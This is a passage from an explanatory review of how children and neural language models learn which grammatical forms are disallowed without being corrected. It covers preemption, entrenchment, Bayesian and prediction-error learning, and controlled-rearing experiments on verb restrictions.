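Hsu and Griffiths built on earlier experiments in which people learning words and concepts were also sensitive to how their examples were chosen, so this sensitivity isn't specific to grammar. It is harder to tell from adults whether the sensitivity is innate, because they have had years of conversation. A small child may not need to reason about where sentences come from. Nearly everything she hears comes from speakers of the language, so she would do well to assume that all of it does.

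### Which sentences are alternatives?

To treat "made the baby laugh" as a competitor, a child needs to know what "laughed the baby" would mean, even though nobody says it. She could work this out from "rolled the ball" if she has a general idea of how sentence structure expresses meaning. Pinker proposed that this idea is innate. His linking rules connect parts of a verb's meaning to positions in the sentence, so that whoever acts becomes the subject and whatever the action affects becomes the direct object. "Pour" describes how a liquid moves and "fill" describes the state of a container, so the rules predict that the liquid will be the object of "pour" and the container the object of "fill".

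In this account, an alternation is a change of meaning that only verbs in certain narrow classes can undergo. "Throw" and "kick" describe a sudden force that sends something flying, and both allow the double-object form ("kick me the ball"). "Carry" and "pull" describe a continuous force and don't allow it. To form the classes, the child uses an innate list of the features of meaning that matter to grammar. Without the list, she might group verbs by whether the action is noisy or fun.

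Perfors and colleagues object that kicking a ball is no more likely to give it to somebody than carrying it is, so possession doesn't explain why "kick" and "carry" differ. Some exceptions still have to be learned verb by verb. In *A Semantics-Based Approach to the “no negative evidence” problem*, Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2009) therefore proposed a single learning mechanism that uses both a verb's meaning and its frequency.

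Pinker's list is harder to do without than his classes. When Perfors and colleagues added a label for meaning to each verb, the version of their model that formed classes used the labels sensibly with new verbs. It still worked when three labels each matched the right class only 60% of the time. But it failed with 13 features, six of which grouped all the verbs together and seven of which varied at random. A child could notice far more than 13 things about an event, so something has to narrow them down. That could be an innate list for grammar or a more general tendency to notice who caused what.

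The model also started with the two dative constructions and the knowledge that they were the ones to compare. Perfors and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they have explained how a learner rules out a form she is considering, but not how she decides which forms to consider.

Learners may supply some of the candidates themselves. *How Nature Meets Nurture* (Lidz and Gagliardi, 2015) describes a 2009 experiment in which Takahashi taught an invented language to adults and 18-month-olds. Certain words tended to appear and disappear together, which marked them as phrases, but no phrase ever moved from its usual place. Both age groups still distinguished new sentences in which a whole phrase had moved from those in which words from different phrases had moved. Lidz and Gagliardi think the learners may have known in advance that languages move phrases. But even the infants had heard questions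 such as "What did you eat?", and moving a whole phrase also keeps more of the familiar word sequences together.

### "Another one"

The longest dispute over what a learner needs in advance concerns the word "one". In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", "one" means "red ball". Linguists have traditionally assumed that such a word can stand only for a unit of sentence structure, so "red ball" must be a unit within "this red ball", of a size they call N′ (pronounced "N-bar"). "Ball" can be an N′ by itself, as well as a plain noun. In the traditional analysis, "one" replaces an N′ but never a plain noun, which is why "\*the edge of the cup and the one of the bowl" sounds wrong.

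Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003), in *What infants know about syntax but couldn't have learned*, asked how a child could discover that "one" stands for an N′ such as "red ball". A child who thinks it stands for the plain noun "ball" will rarely notice her mistake, because every red ball is a ball. She would have to hear something like "Chris has a red ball but Max doesn't have one" when Max has a blue ball. Among nearly 55,000 adult utterances to two children, Lidz and colleagues found 792 in which "one" referred back to something. Only two of these clearly showed that it stood for an N′, and four were ungrammatical.

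Lidz and colleagues then showed 24 infants of about 18 months a yellow bottle while a voice named it, followed by a yellow bottle and a blue one side by side. Infants who heard "What do you see now?" looked longer at the blue bottle, while those who heard "Do you see another one?" looked longer at the yellow one. In a follow-up experiment, asking for "another yellow bottle" also drew infants to the yellow one, but asking for "another bottle" did not. Infants therefore seemed to understand "one" as "yellow bottle". The researchers concluded that innate grammar keeps children from considering that "one" could stand for just the noun "bottle".

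Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, replied that children do have evidence, in the things that "one" never refers to. If it meant only "ball", speakers who had just mentioned a red ball should sometimes use it for a blue one. Regier and Gahl's learner considers four hypotheses, the correct one and three under which "one" means "ball", and begins with no preference. If balls come in $c$ colours, the size principle makes each use of "one" for a red ball $c$ times as probable under the correct hypothesis. After $n$ such uses, the learner's confidence in it is

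$$\frac{1}{1+3c^{-n}}.$$

With only two colours, five uses of "one" raise the probability that it means "red ball" from 25% to 91%. Lidz and colleagues found 31 suitable sentences in 164 hours of recordings, so a child might hear five in about 26 hours of conversation. Regier and Gahl set aside sentences in which the speaker stresses "red", where "one" does mean just "ball".

Pearl and Lidz (2009) found in *When Domain-General Learning Fails and When It Succeeds* that the same reasoning can also mislead the learner. Children often hear sentences such as "Look, a bottle! Another one!", in which "one" replaces a noun alone. If "one" stands for an N′, it should sometimes replace an adjective and a noun together. Pearl and Lidz estimated that about a quarter of N′ units contain an adjective, so each time "one" replaces a noun alone, the odds of the wrong hypothesis rise by a factor of about 1.3.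 These sentences outnumbered the helpful ones, such as those with "a red bottle", by about 20 to 1, and a learner who used them all concluded that "one" stands for a plain noun. Pearl and Lidz solved this by having the learner ignore sentences in which she already knows which object the speaker means.

Pearl and Mis instead gave their learner more evidence. In "Look at the cute penguin. I want to hug it", "it" stands for the whole phrase "the cute penguin", including the adjective. Such sentences are indirect positive evidence about "one", because a learner who applies the same pattern to "one" will expect it to stand for a phrase that includes the adjective. Pearl and Mis simulated what a child hears between 14 and 18 months and compared five learners.

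| What the learner uses | "One" is an N′ | "One" includes the adjective | Looks at the matching bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unambiguous sentences | 50% | 50% | 47.5% |
| The same, with plain nouns excluded innately | 100% | 50% | 49.2% |
| Ambiguous sentences too, except the misleading ones | 99% | 96% | 57.4% |
| All sentences with "one" | 25% | 38% | 46.4% |
| All of those, plus other pronouns | 37% | 100% | 58.7% |

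The infants looked at the matching bottle 58.7% of the time. The innate rule meant to explain this behaviour doesn't produce it, because "bottle" can also be an N′ and the rule doesn't determine whether to include "yellow". The learner in the last row behaves like the infants but still tends to treat "one" as a plain noun. The experiment therefore can't show that infants have the adult grammar.

The exact match in the last row is less impressive than it looks because Pearl and Mis took the 58.7% figure from the experiment and used it in the simulation as the looking rate of any learner certain that the adjective belongs. The fourth learner's failure also depends on the assumption that ten properties of an object are noticeable at a time. With 20 or more, it can succeed, while the last learner's behaviour stays the same.

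That learner would accept "the one of the bowl" and have to discover later that it is wrong. According to Pearl and Mis, Foraker et al. (2009) describe how a learner could discover this from indirect negative evidence, by noticing that "one" never appears in places where nouns like "edge" do. Toddlers may not know enough about how concepts relate to sentence structure to do this.

All five learners begin with the categories noun, N′ and noun phrase, and with the assumption that "one" belongs to the same category as the words it replaces. Pearl and Mis think children could learn both from the contexts in which words occur, but their simulation doesn't show this. Payne and colleagues disputed the assumption about "one" in 2013, arguing that it need only match the kind of meaning, not the grammatical unit.

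### Questions that nobody asks

English speakers accept "What did Jack say that Lily bought?" but not "\*What did Jack hear the rumour that Lily bought?" Linguists call structures like "the rumour that Lily bought" islands, because a question word can't leave them. Children hear few long questions of any kind, so they can infer little from the absence of a particular one.

Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse (2013) built a learner that pools evidence across questions. It lists the phrases on the path from the question word to the gap where its answer would go, then breaks the list into overlapping groups of three. It rates a long question as acceptable if its groups are common in shorter questions, and as bad if it contains a group that hardly ever occurs. This combines indirect positive and indirect negative evidence, without a rule that mentions islands. But the learner must already know how to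 analyse sentences into phrases, follow the path and use groups of the right size. Pearl and Sprouse concluded that it needs fewer language-specific biases than earlier theories did, but that the origin of the remaining ones is still a difficult question. *Eighteen-month-old infants represent nonlocal syntactic dependencies* (Perkins and Lidz, 2021) reports that infants can already connect distant parts of a sentence at that age, which is early but still allows 18 months for learning.

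Lidz and Gagliardi give an example that is harder for any account based on absence to explain. "Herself" can refer to Sally or Jane in "Sally knew which picture of herself Jane put on the wall", but only to Jane in "Sally knew how proud of herself Jane was". Leddon and Lidz searched 10,000 question phrases in speech to children and found none that contained a word like "herself", yet four-year-olds understood the difference. Since children hear neither sentence, they can't learn from absence that one has two meanings and the other only one. They could still learn this from other sentences, but in 2015 Lidz and Gagliardi knew of no proposal for how general learning mechanisms would do so.

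### What counts as evidence?

Lidz and Gagliardi accept that children use statistics. They distinguish the input, which is everything the child hears, from the intake, which is the part she learns from. In their view, Universal Grammar, an innate specification of the possible human grammars, lets the child predict what she would hear under each one, and so identify which facts are worth counting.

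Their main example is Kannada, a language of southern India, which has two ways to say "Hari sent the book to Rashmi". In one, the verb has an extra ending and the recipient must be able to own the book, so this form can't be used to say that Hari sent a book to Bangalore. Viau and Lidz proposed in 2011 that children identify this form by counting how often its recipients are people or animals. Once children have identified it, its structure also determines what pronouns can refer to in sentences they almost never hear. The count would be useless to a learner who didn't connect recipients with ownership. Children might learn that connection from everyday experience of giving, but it is less clear how such experience would teach them about the pronouns.

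Children don't always favour the most reliable evidence. Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, divides nouns into four classes. A noun's biological meaning, such as whether it refers to a woman, predicts its class better than its sound does. When meaning and sound conflicted, children aged four to seven often went by sound. Lidz and Gagliardi suggest that children may have an innate preference for sound, or may rely on it because they can track a word's sound before they know its meaning. Only the first explanation requires an innate bias about grammar, so a gap between the input children hear and the intake they learn from doesn't by itself support Universal Grammar.

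Korean shows what can happen when children lack the evidence to choose between two meanings. The Korean for "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie" could mean that he ate none or that he didn't eat them all. Han, Lidz and Musolino found that roughly half of both adults and four-year-olds allowed only "none", while the other half allowed "not all", and that children's choices were unrelated to their parents'. Lidz and Gagliardi infer that innate grammar offers both options and that children choose at random. The split also counts against applying the Subset Principle to meanings. Whenever he ate none, it is also true that he didn't eat them all, so a learner following the principle should always start with "none" and keep it unless there is evidence for the other meaning.

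### What remains of the poverty of the stimulus?

According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children know things about their language that they couldn't have learned from what they hear, so this knowledge must be innate. Regier and Gahl identify a version that depends on the false assumption that sentences compatible with two grammars can't help a learner choose between them. Such sentences can help if one grammar also predicts others that the learner never hears. That version of the argument fails even if Regier and Gahl's account of "one" is wrong.

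Indirect negative evidence doesn't help when the learner has never considered the missing form, or when the form would be too rare for her to notice its absence even if the language allowed it. It also doesn't supply the categories she uses to count forms. Pearl and Lidz (2008) write that probabilistic learning "dovetails with a defined hypothesis space; it does not replace it". Regier and Gahl agree that all learning needs constraints, and ask only whether the constraints on learning grammar are specific to grammar.

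Expected rates and assumptions about sampling probably aren't innate. Neither side has shown whether the categories and the choice of candidates are innate or learned. Pearl and Mis suggest treating "innate" as a placeholder for any component until someone shows how it could be learned. On that view, supporting the claim that children learn N′ from speech requires demonstrating a learner that starts without N′ and acquires it from the amount and kind of speech that children hear.

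## How could prediction turn silence into evidence?

A Bayesian learner weighs hypotheses, such as "'donate' alternates" and "'donate' takes only the prepositional form". A simpler learner might keep guessing what she is about to hear. If she expects "mouses" but hears "mice", she can expect "mouses" a little less next time. Nobody has to correct her, and she doesn't need a list of the forms she has never heard.

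Rats learn this way. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Rescorla taught rats that a tone came before a mild electric shock, so they froze when they heard it. Other rats heard just as many tones followed by shocks, but also some tones without shocks. The more of these extra tones they heard, the less they froze, so they must have learned from the shocks that didn't come. Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013) argue in *Error and expectation in language learning* that children learn plurals by the same process.

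### Unlearning "mouses"

In 1972, Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for this kind of learning. The learner notices *cues*, such as a tone, and anticipates *outcomes*, such as a shock. Each cue has a strength $V$ for each outcome, and the learner's expectation of an outcome is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each event, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

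$$\Delta V=\alpha\beta\left(\lambda-\sum V\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. Cues that were absent don't change. If the learner expected an outcome that didn't occur, the bracket is negative and her expectation falls. If she didn't expect it at all, the bracket is zero and she learns nothing from its absence. This partly answers Pinker's objection to learning from absence, because only the forms she expects at that moment matter.

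Suppose a child has learned from "cats", "cups" and "dogs" that people add "-s" to a word when they name several things. The cue "several things" has a strength of 0.8 for this outcome. She has never heard "mice", so the cue "group of mice" has a strength of 0. When she sees some mice, she expects "-s" with a total strength of 0.8 and says "mouses". Then somebody says, "Look at the mice!" If $\alpha\beta$ is 0.1, each cue's strength for "-s" falls by 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08.

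The next few regular plurals restore "several things" to 0.8, but they can't restore "group of mice", because no mice are present when people talk about cups. The losses to "group of mice" therefore build up, while it gains strength as a cue for "mice". The table assumes that regular plurals fully restore "several things" each time and keep it from becoming a cue for "mice".

| Times she has heard "mice" | Strength of "group of mice" for "-s" | Total expectation of "-s" | Expectation of "mice" |
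|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 6 | −0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 10 | −0.52 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 20 | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

From the sixth hearing on, she expects "mice" more than "mouses", even though she never considered whether there was an exception. She still expects "cats" as strongly as before, because the negative strength is attached only to mice.

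Ramscar and his colleagues ran a fuller simulation with "mouse", "mice" and 28 regular nouns. It had four cues for "mice": stuff in general, several things, anything mouse-like, and a group of mice. All four are present whenever a child sees mice and hears the word, so successful predictions support them equally. The learner can separate them only when a cue wrongly predicts "mice", as when several things are present but people say "cups", or something mouse-like is present but they say "mouse". The simulated learner first favoured "mice", then "mouses", then "mice" again, a U-shaped pattern that children often show too. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used nouns from recordings of American adults talking to children.

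The simulation shows that prediction errors are enough to remove "mouses", given suitable cues and outcomes. But the researchers chose the cues and outcomes, including the "-s" ending as a separate outcome. Plurals are also an easy case, because a noun normally has only one plural form. To apply the formula to "laughed the baby", researchers would have to decide which features of the scene are cues and whether the outcome is a word, a word order or a whole construction.

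### Looking at cats and saying "mice"

In *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) showed that children can improve without hearing the correct form. They first established that children who say "mouses" often know "mice". Twelve children, averaging about four years old, produced the correct irregular plural only 20% of the time, but they preferred it to the wrong one 66% of the time when two puppets each offered a form, and matched it to the right picture 81% of the time.

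In the second study, ten children aged five and six named the same pictures four times over nine days. The experimenter praised every answer, right or wrong. The children averaged 3.3 correct irregular plurals out of six in the first two sessions and 3.9 in the last two. They might have heard "mice" at home between sessions, so in the third study children did all four rounds within 20 minutes in the laboratory. The improvement was smaller, from 2.5 to 2.8. Children who began with some irregular plurals improved, while those who began with almost none got slightly worse.

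The 2013 experiment tested the prediction that practice with *regular* plurals would make younger children say "mouses" more often and older children say it less often. In a young child, the expectation of "-s" is still growing, so practice should strengthen it and produce more errors. In an older child, that expectation has nearly stopped growing, so practice should mainly sharpen the difference between the cues for regular and irregular nouns.

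Ramscar and his colleagues recruited 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. Each child named pictures of six irregular and six regular nouns for a Cookie Monster puppet. Half the children then played a memory game with pictures of regular nouns only, such as rats and ducks, answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the puppet had seen things with that name before. Neither they nor the experimenter had to say a plural noun. The other children played the game with blocks of colour. Afterwards, all the children named the original pictures again.

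| Children who saw regular nouns | Errors like "mouses" before, out of six | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds (average 4 years 6 months) | 2.54 | 3.27 |
| Six-year-olds (average 6 years 7 months) | 2.25 | 1.50 |

The colour game made little difference at either age. The experimenters assigned children to the games at random and both groups practised naming, so that practice can't easily explain the result. However, each trained age group had only about 15 children. The younger children's increase is also statistically weak when measured by the number of errors, since the published test statistic corresponds to a two-sided $p$ of about 0.10. A second scoring method, which also took account of missing answers and singular forms, gave a clearer result.

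It is less certain that the formula explains the older children's improvement. Seeing a picture of ducks can change the strength only of cues that are present. If a child half expects "mice" when she sees ducks, "several things" becomes a weaker cue for "mice", which by itself makes her slightly *less* likely to say "mice" later. The simulation that produced the prediction included one occurrence of "mice" among 29 regular plurals in its training, but the children's memory game had no irregular nouns.

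Ramscar and Yarlett had also found opposite effects at the two ages in a similar memory game, though theirs included pictures of the irregular nouns. They explained their results without prediction errors. In their model, seeing mice silently reactivates the word "mice" and strengthens it, while the better-practised "-s" competes with it. Regular plurals start out stronger, but each form's strength has a limit, so "mice" eventually catches up. They also questioned accounts based on error, because the children said no plurals during the game that they could have compared with the correct ones. In the 2013 paper, the error is in what children silently expect, which answers this objection. Both models predict the U shape, so it can't be used to choose between them.

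A later experiment only partly supports this. Kueser, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to Plurals Can Help or Hurt Plural Production*, showed 96 pictures of regular plurals to 40 children aged four and five, half of whom had a developmental language disorder. Afterwards, the children did better on irregular plurals but worse on regular ones. If hearing or thinking of "cats" strengthens the "-s" ending, regular plurals should be the least likely to get worse.

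Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024), in *Of Mouses and Mans*, tested whether children learn most from hearing "mice" straight after saying "mouses", as they might if error drives learning. In a picture-description game with 56 three- and four-year-olds, children who heard the right plural before their turn reduced their errors from 68% to 48%. Those who spoke first and then heard it went from 69% to 64%, which was not a reliable improvement. Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky (2022), in *Of mouses and mans*, reported interim results from a simpler version of the game, in which children improved either way, with no advantage for making the mistake first. These results count against any special benefit from *saying* the wrong form. They are weaker evidence against prediction, because a child looking at two snowmen may silently expect "snowmans" before the experimenter speaks.

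### How a language model learns from the next word

Nobody can inspect a four-year-old's expectations, but a language model's expectations are numbers that researchers can read. A neural language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Given the beginning of a text, it calculates a score $z_i$ for every word in its vocabulary (in practice, many entries are fragments of words) and converts the scores into probabilities:

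$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

During training, the model gets the word that really comes next, $c$. Its error is $-\ln p_c$, the *surprisal* of that word, which is large when the model gave the word a low probability. Training then changes all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, sets out these steps. To find the direction for the scores, write the error as $-z_c+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and differentiate:

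$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_c)}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for every other word. Each step moves the scores in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to $y_i-p_i$. The score of the word that occurred goes up, and every other score goes down in proportion to that word's probability. The bracket in the Rescorla-Wagner formula has the same form, an outcome minus an expectation.

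Suppose a model has read "She explained" and its vocabulary has only three words that could come next. The text continues with "the", as in "She explained the answer to me". For simplicity, this example updates the scores directly, with a step size of 1, far larger than in real training.

| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50% | +0.5 | 68% |
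| me | 30% | −0.3 | 18% |
| it | 20% | −0.2 | 14% |

The model now assigns "me" a lower probability after "explained", although nothing in the text indicated that "explained me" is wrong. The probability of "it" has fallen too, even though "She explained it" is good English. The difference emerges only over many sentences, because "it" sometimes does come next, which raises its score again. If a word follows "explained" with frequency $f$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the average change in its score is proportional to $f-p$, which is zero once the probability matches the frequency. For "me", $f$ is close to zero, so nearly every sentence with "explained" lowers its score.

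The pushes also get weaker as the word's probability falls. A word with a probability of 30% loses 0.3 from its score, but a word with a probability of 0.1% loses only 0.001. If there were only two possible words, the missing word's probability would eventually fall in inverse proportion to the number of sentences, so each halving would take about twice as many sentences as the one before, and the probability would never reach zero. Like the Bayesian learner, the model learns little from the absence of a word it had given a low probability.

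This kind of training has features of both entrenchment and preemption. Every sentence in which another word follows "explained" lowers the probability of "me" in that position, as entrenchment requires. But the model calculates its probabilities from all the preceding text. If that text has just mentioned that I asked a question, "me" may start with a higher probability and lose more of it when "the" appears instead. This is closer to preemption.

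### What "told me" does to "explained me"

In the three-word example, the scores after "explained" were independent of everything else. In a real network, the same adjustable numbers help produce the scores after every verb, so training on a sentence with "told" also changes the scores after "explained".

Ren separates the effect of one training example on another prediction into three factors. The first is the prediction gap, $y-p$, in the example the model has just seen. The second is the similarity between the two contexts, which determines how much of the change carries over. The third is normalisation, which accounts for the probabilities having to add up to one.

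The last layer of a network shows how the similarity works. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and the score of "me" is the product $u_{\text{me}}\cdot h$, where $u_{\text{me}}$ is another list of numbers belonging to that word. When the model reads "told me", training adds a multiple of $h_{\text{told}}$ to $u_{\text{me}}$. If $\eta$ is the step size and the earlier layers stay fixed, the score of "me" after "explained" then changes by

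$$\eta\,(1-p_{\text{me after told}})\;h_{\text{told}}\cdot h_{\text{explained}}.$$

This is positive if the two lists are similar, which they probably will be, because "tell" and "explain" occur in many of the same surroundings. Hearing "told me" therefore makes "explained me" more likely. This indirect positive evidence works against the indirect negative evidence from sentences with "explained".

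Which effect is stronger can change during training. Suppose the similarity between "told" and "explained" is 0.5, "me" follows "told" half the time, and the model reads ten sentences with "told" for every one with "explained". Early on, the model gives "me" a probability of 20% after either verb. Later, the probability after "told" is close to 50%, and the probability after "explained" has risen too.

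| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "me" after "told" | 20% | 49% |
| Probability of "me" after "explained" | 20% | 40% |
| Push on "explained me" from ten sentences with "told" | +1.50 | +0.05 |
| Push from one sentence with "explained" | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Total | +1.30 | −0.35 |

The pushes are in units of the step size. Early on, the model overgeneralises from "told me" because it still predicts "me" poorly there, so each example changes it a lot. Once it predicts what follows "told" well, those sentences change it little, and the steady absence of "me" after "explained" has the larger effect. A single training procedure can therefore produce an error and then remove it, as children do, without a separate mechanism for removing it.

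The model won't always learn to avoid "explained me" from its absence, though. Sentences with "explained" also slightly lower the probability of "me" after "told", and the next "told me" raises it again after both verbs. The more similar the model's representations of the two verbs are, the longer this continues. If the representations were identical, "me" would have the same probability after both verbs, and no amount of text could change that. Rare verbs are harder still, because they appear in few sentences that could offset those with similar, more common verbs.

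Similarity can also help a learner retreat. Sentences with "explained" lower the probability of "me" after other verbs with similar representations, so a model may learn to avoid "whispered me" partly from verbs it has seen more often. The result depends on which verbs the network represents as similar, and training determines that. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned a language. But a model that starts from random numbers must first learn that "tell" and "explain" are alike, and then how they differ. Researchers can't use the formulas to predict how much text this takes for a particular verb, but they can measure it by training models on text they have chosen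 or altered.

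## Do neural language models learn which verbs resist a construction?

A small language model trained only to predict words can't answer questions about grammar, but researchers can read off the probability it gives to each word of "Mom laughed the baby". They convert each probability to its surprisal and usually average over the $n$ words of the sentence:

$$S=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

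This average is only a proxy for unacceptability, because rare words raise it even when a sentence is good. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ as little as possible except in the point of grammar being tested. "The meeting lasted one hour" and "\*One hour was lasted by the meeting" share nearly all their words, so the rarity of "meeting" largely cancels out. But passives are rarer than actives with almost every verb, so the gap between these two sentences is evidence that the model has learned the restriction on "last" only if it is larger than the gap for a verb like "drop", which allows the passive.

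### Do the models have the restrictions?

Ordinary intransitive verbs are the simplest case. In *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained several models on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor slept today" and "\*The doctor slept the patient today", grouping the verbs into eight bands by their frequency in the training data. A plain neural network performed above chance in five bands. Two networks that also learned to analyse sentence structure did so in all eight, even with verbs they had seen only twice.

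These scores combine verbs like "sleep" with verbs like "cure", which need an object. In the tests with passives, the models did better on rare verbs that take an object than on rare ones that don't. Wilcox and colleagues infer that the models treat any verb as allowing a passive until training provides a lot of indirect negative evidence against it. Children make a similar mistake when they say "Don't giggle me", which gives an object to a verb that doesn't take one.

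Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, collected 50,136 judgements from 1,011 people, who moved a slider to show which of two dative sentences they preferred. Linguists classify half of the 200 verbs as alternating and the other half as allowing only the prepositional form. People's preferences formed a continuum, and the two groups of verbs overlapped. The preferences of the larger of two GPT-2 models correlated with people's at 0.73 across verbs. However, that model was trained on roughly eight billion words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

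In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2026) used a more realistic amount of text to study the passive. They first asked 84 English speakers to rate active and passive sentences from 0 to 100, and kept the answers of the 60 who rated the filler sentences sensibly. They then calculated each verb's *passive drop*, its active rating minus its passive rating. The drop averaged 8.9 points for verbs like "push" and "drop" but 61.9 for "last", "require" and "take" in sentences about duration. It was only 8.4 points for verbs like "emit" and "radiate", which linguists had also listed as resisting the passive.

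They then trained five models on 100 million words from web pages. They estimate that an English speaker hears between 26 and 91 million words by the age of 13. Across the 28 verbs, the models' passive drops correlated with people's at 0.91. A much simpler program that only tracked sequences of up to three words did fairly well, at 0.68, probably because "was lasted by" is a very rare sequence.

The models did much worse on a larger set of ratings, covering 475 verbs, that Ambridge and colleagues published in 2016, where the correlation fell to 0.42. Those ratings are noisier, which lowers the best score any model could get, but the models also made recognisable mistakes, such as underestimating how strongly "last" and "lack" resist the passive. The verbs that passivise well in Leong and Linzen's own set are all fairly common, so the high correlation on that set can't show whether a model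 would accept the passive of "defenestrate" after seeing the verb a few times in the active.

### Taking the passives away

Researchers can use controlled rearing to find out, at least in principle, what the models learned the restrictions from, which correlations can't reveal. They remove, change or add chosen sentences in a corpus and train new models from scratch on the result. If these models consistently differ from models trained on the original text, the altered sentences must be the reason.

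Leong and Linzen used this method to test whether "last" resists the passive because it so rarely appears there. Their corpus had 723 active sentences in which "last" took an object and only four that their software classed as passive, a ratio of about 181 to 1. "Drop" had 3,279 active sentences and 1,146 passives, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. To give "drop" the same ratio as "last", they deleted all but 18 of its passives and a few of its active sentences. They did this for each pairing of one of four ordinary verbs with "last", "cost" or "resemble", and trained five models on each of the 12 altered corpora.

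In all 12 cases, the ordinary verb's passive drop grew by 2 to 4 points on the models' logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, its passive became between 7 and 55 times less probable relative to its active. Yet "drop" still did not resist the passive as strongly as "last" does, although the two verbs now had the same ratio. Only "hit" ended up resisting the passive as strongly as its partner, "resemble", and that was because "resemble" had unexpectedly become more acceptable in the passive.

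This is limited evidence that the models learn from absence. The new models were trained on almost as many active sentences with "drop" as before, but over 1,100 fewer passives. They may have given "was dropped by" a lower probability just because they had less positive evidence for it, even if its absence did not count as evidence against it.

Meaning might account for the rest of the difference. Pinker proposed that a verb allows the passive if its object is affected by the action, as a cup is when somebody drops it. Leong and Linzen tried to make "last" look like such a verb by putting it into active sentences that had contained "drop", which produced sentences such as one about a pilot who "lasted" a bomb into the water. They deleted an equal number of the verb's own active sentences to keep its frequency the same. When they replaced 70% of a verb's active sentences in this way, its passive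 drop shrank by an average of 2.53 points, compared with 0.16 for verbs they had not changed. The change worked for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Leong and Linzen suspect this is because most uses of "last" have no object, as in "I don't expect it to last", and so were not replaced.

### A verb with no passive

Their final experiment is a better test of the effect of absence. They added an invented verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 active sentences and never in the passive. In some corpora the invented verb replaced verbs that strongly affect their objects, as in "The mob boss murdered the rival gang leader". In others it replaced verbs that don't, as in "The property bordered the national park".

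The more often the models saw the verb in the active, the larger its passive drop became. They never saw it in the passive, so a loss of positive evidence can't explain this. The result also doesn't distinguish entrenchment from preemption, because an active sentence means almost the same as its passive and competes with it. Adults who learned Wonnacott, Newport and Tanenhaus's invented language had the same kind of evidence.

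The effect of meaning was the opposite of what the affectedness hypothesis predicts, which is that verbs passivise more easily when they affect their objects. The invented verb had a larger passive drop after appearing in sentences about murder and robbery. The paper nonetheless presents the experiment as support for the hypothesis, and its general discussion describes verbs from such contexts as more acceptable in the passive, contrary to what Leong and Linzen measured.

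A learner that treats absence as evidence might produce this reversal, because it would expect more passives from a verb like "murder" than from one like "border" and so give their absence more weight. If so, the gap between the two kinds of context should have widened as the models saw more active sentences, but Leong and Linzen found no sign of that. The test sentences may explain the reversal instead. Leong and Linzen tested each model only on the kind of sentence in which it had seen the verb, so the two conditions used different sentences, and those about strong effects were about two words longer. The reversal may also be due to chance, since it was barely significant ($p=0.049$).

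### Does a competing form count for more?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, argue that language models learn restrictions by preemption. They tested 14 older models, the largest more than 500 times the size of the smallest, on 120 verb-alternation pairs (80 dative, 20 causative and 20 locative). For each pair, they subtracted the average surprisal of the conventional sentence, such as "She donated the paintings to the museum", from the average surprisal of the unconventional sentence, such as "\*She donated the museum the paintings".

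In a model with seven billion parameters, the difference averaged 2.41 bits per word for dative verbs that strongly favour one form, 1.12 for verbs that lean towards one, and 0.33 for verbs used about equally in both. Across the 80 dative verbs, the difference correlated at 0.79 with the judgements Hawkins and colleagues collected. Within one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.78 as model size increased.

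To compare preemption with entrenchment, they gave each verb two scores. The preemption score was the conventional form's share of the verb's uses in the two constructions, and the entrenchment score was the logarithm of the verb's total frequency. With total frequency held constant, the preemption score correlated with the surprisal differences at 0.72. With the preemption score held constant, the correlation for total frequency was only 0.24.

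These scores don't measure the two hypotheses well. A verb gets a high preemption score if it strongly favours one construction, whether or not speakers had any reason to use the other. For causatives, Guo and colleagues counted sentences like "The window broke" and "The wind broke the window", and put "made the window break" in a separate category. The score for "laugh" therefore seems to depend mostly on how often the verb appears in intransitive sentences, which is the evidence that matters for entrenchment.

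Total frequency is also a weak competing predictor. "Give" is very common, but entrenchment doesn't predict that it should resist either dative form, because people use it in both. Analyzing verbs like "give" together with verbs like "donate" therefore makes total frequency look less important than it may be. Guo and colleagues checked whether total frequency mattered more for verbs with a strong preference and found that it didn't, which is better evidence against entrenchment than the comparison of 0.72 with 0.24.

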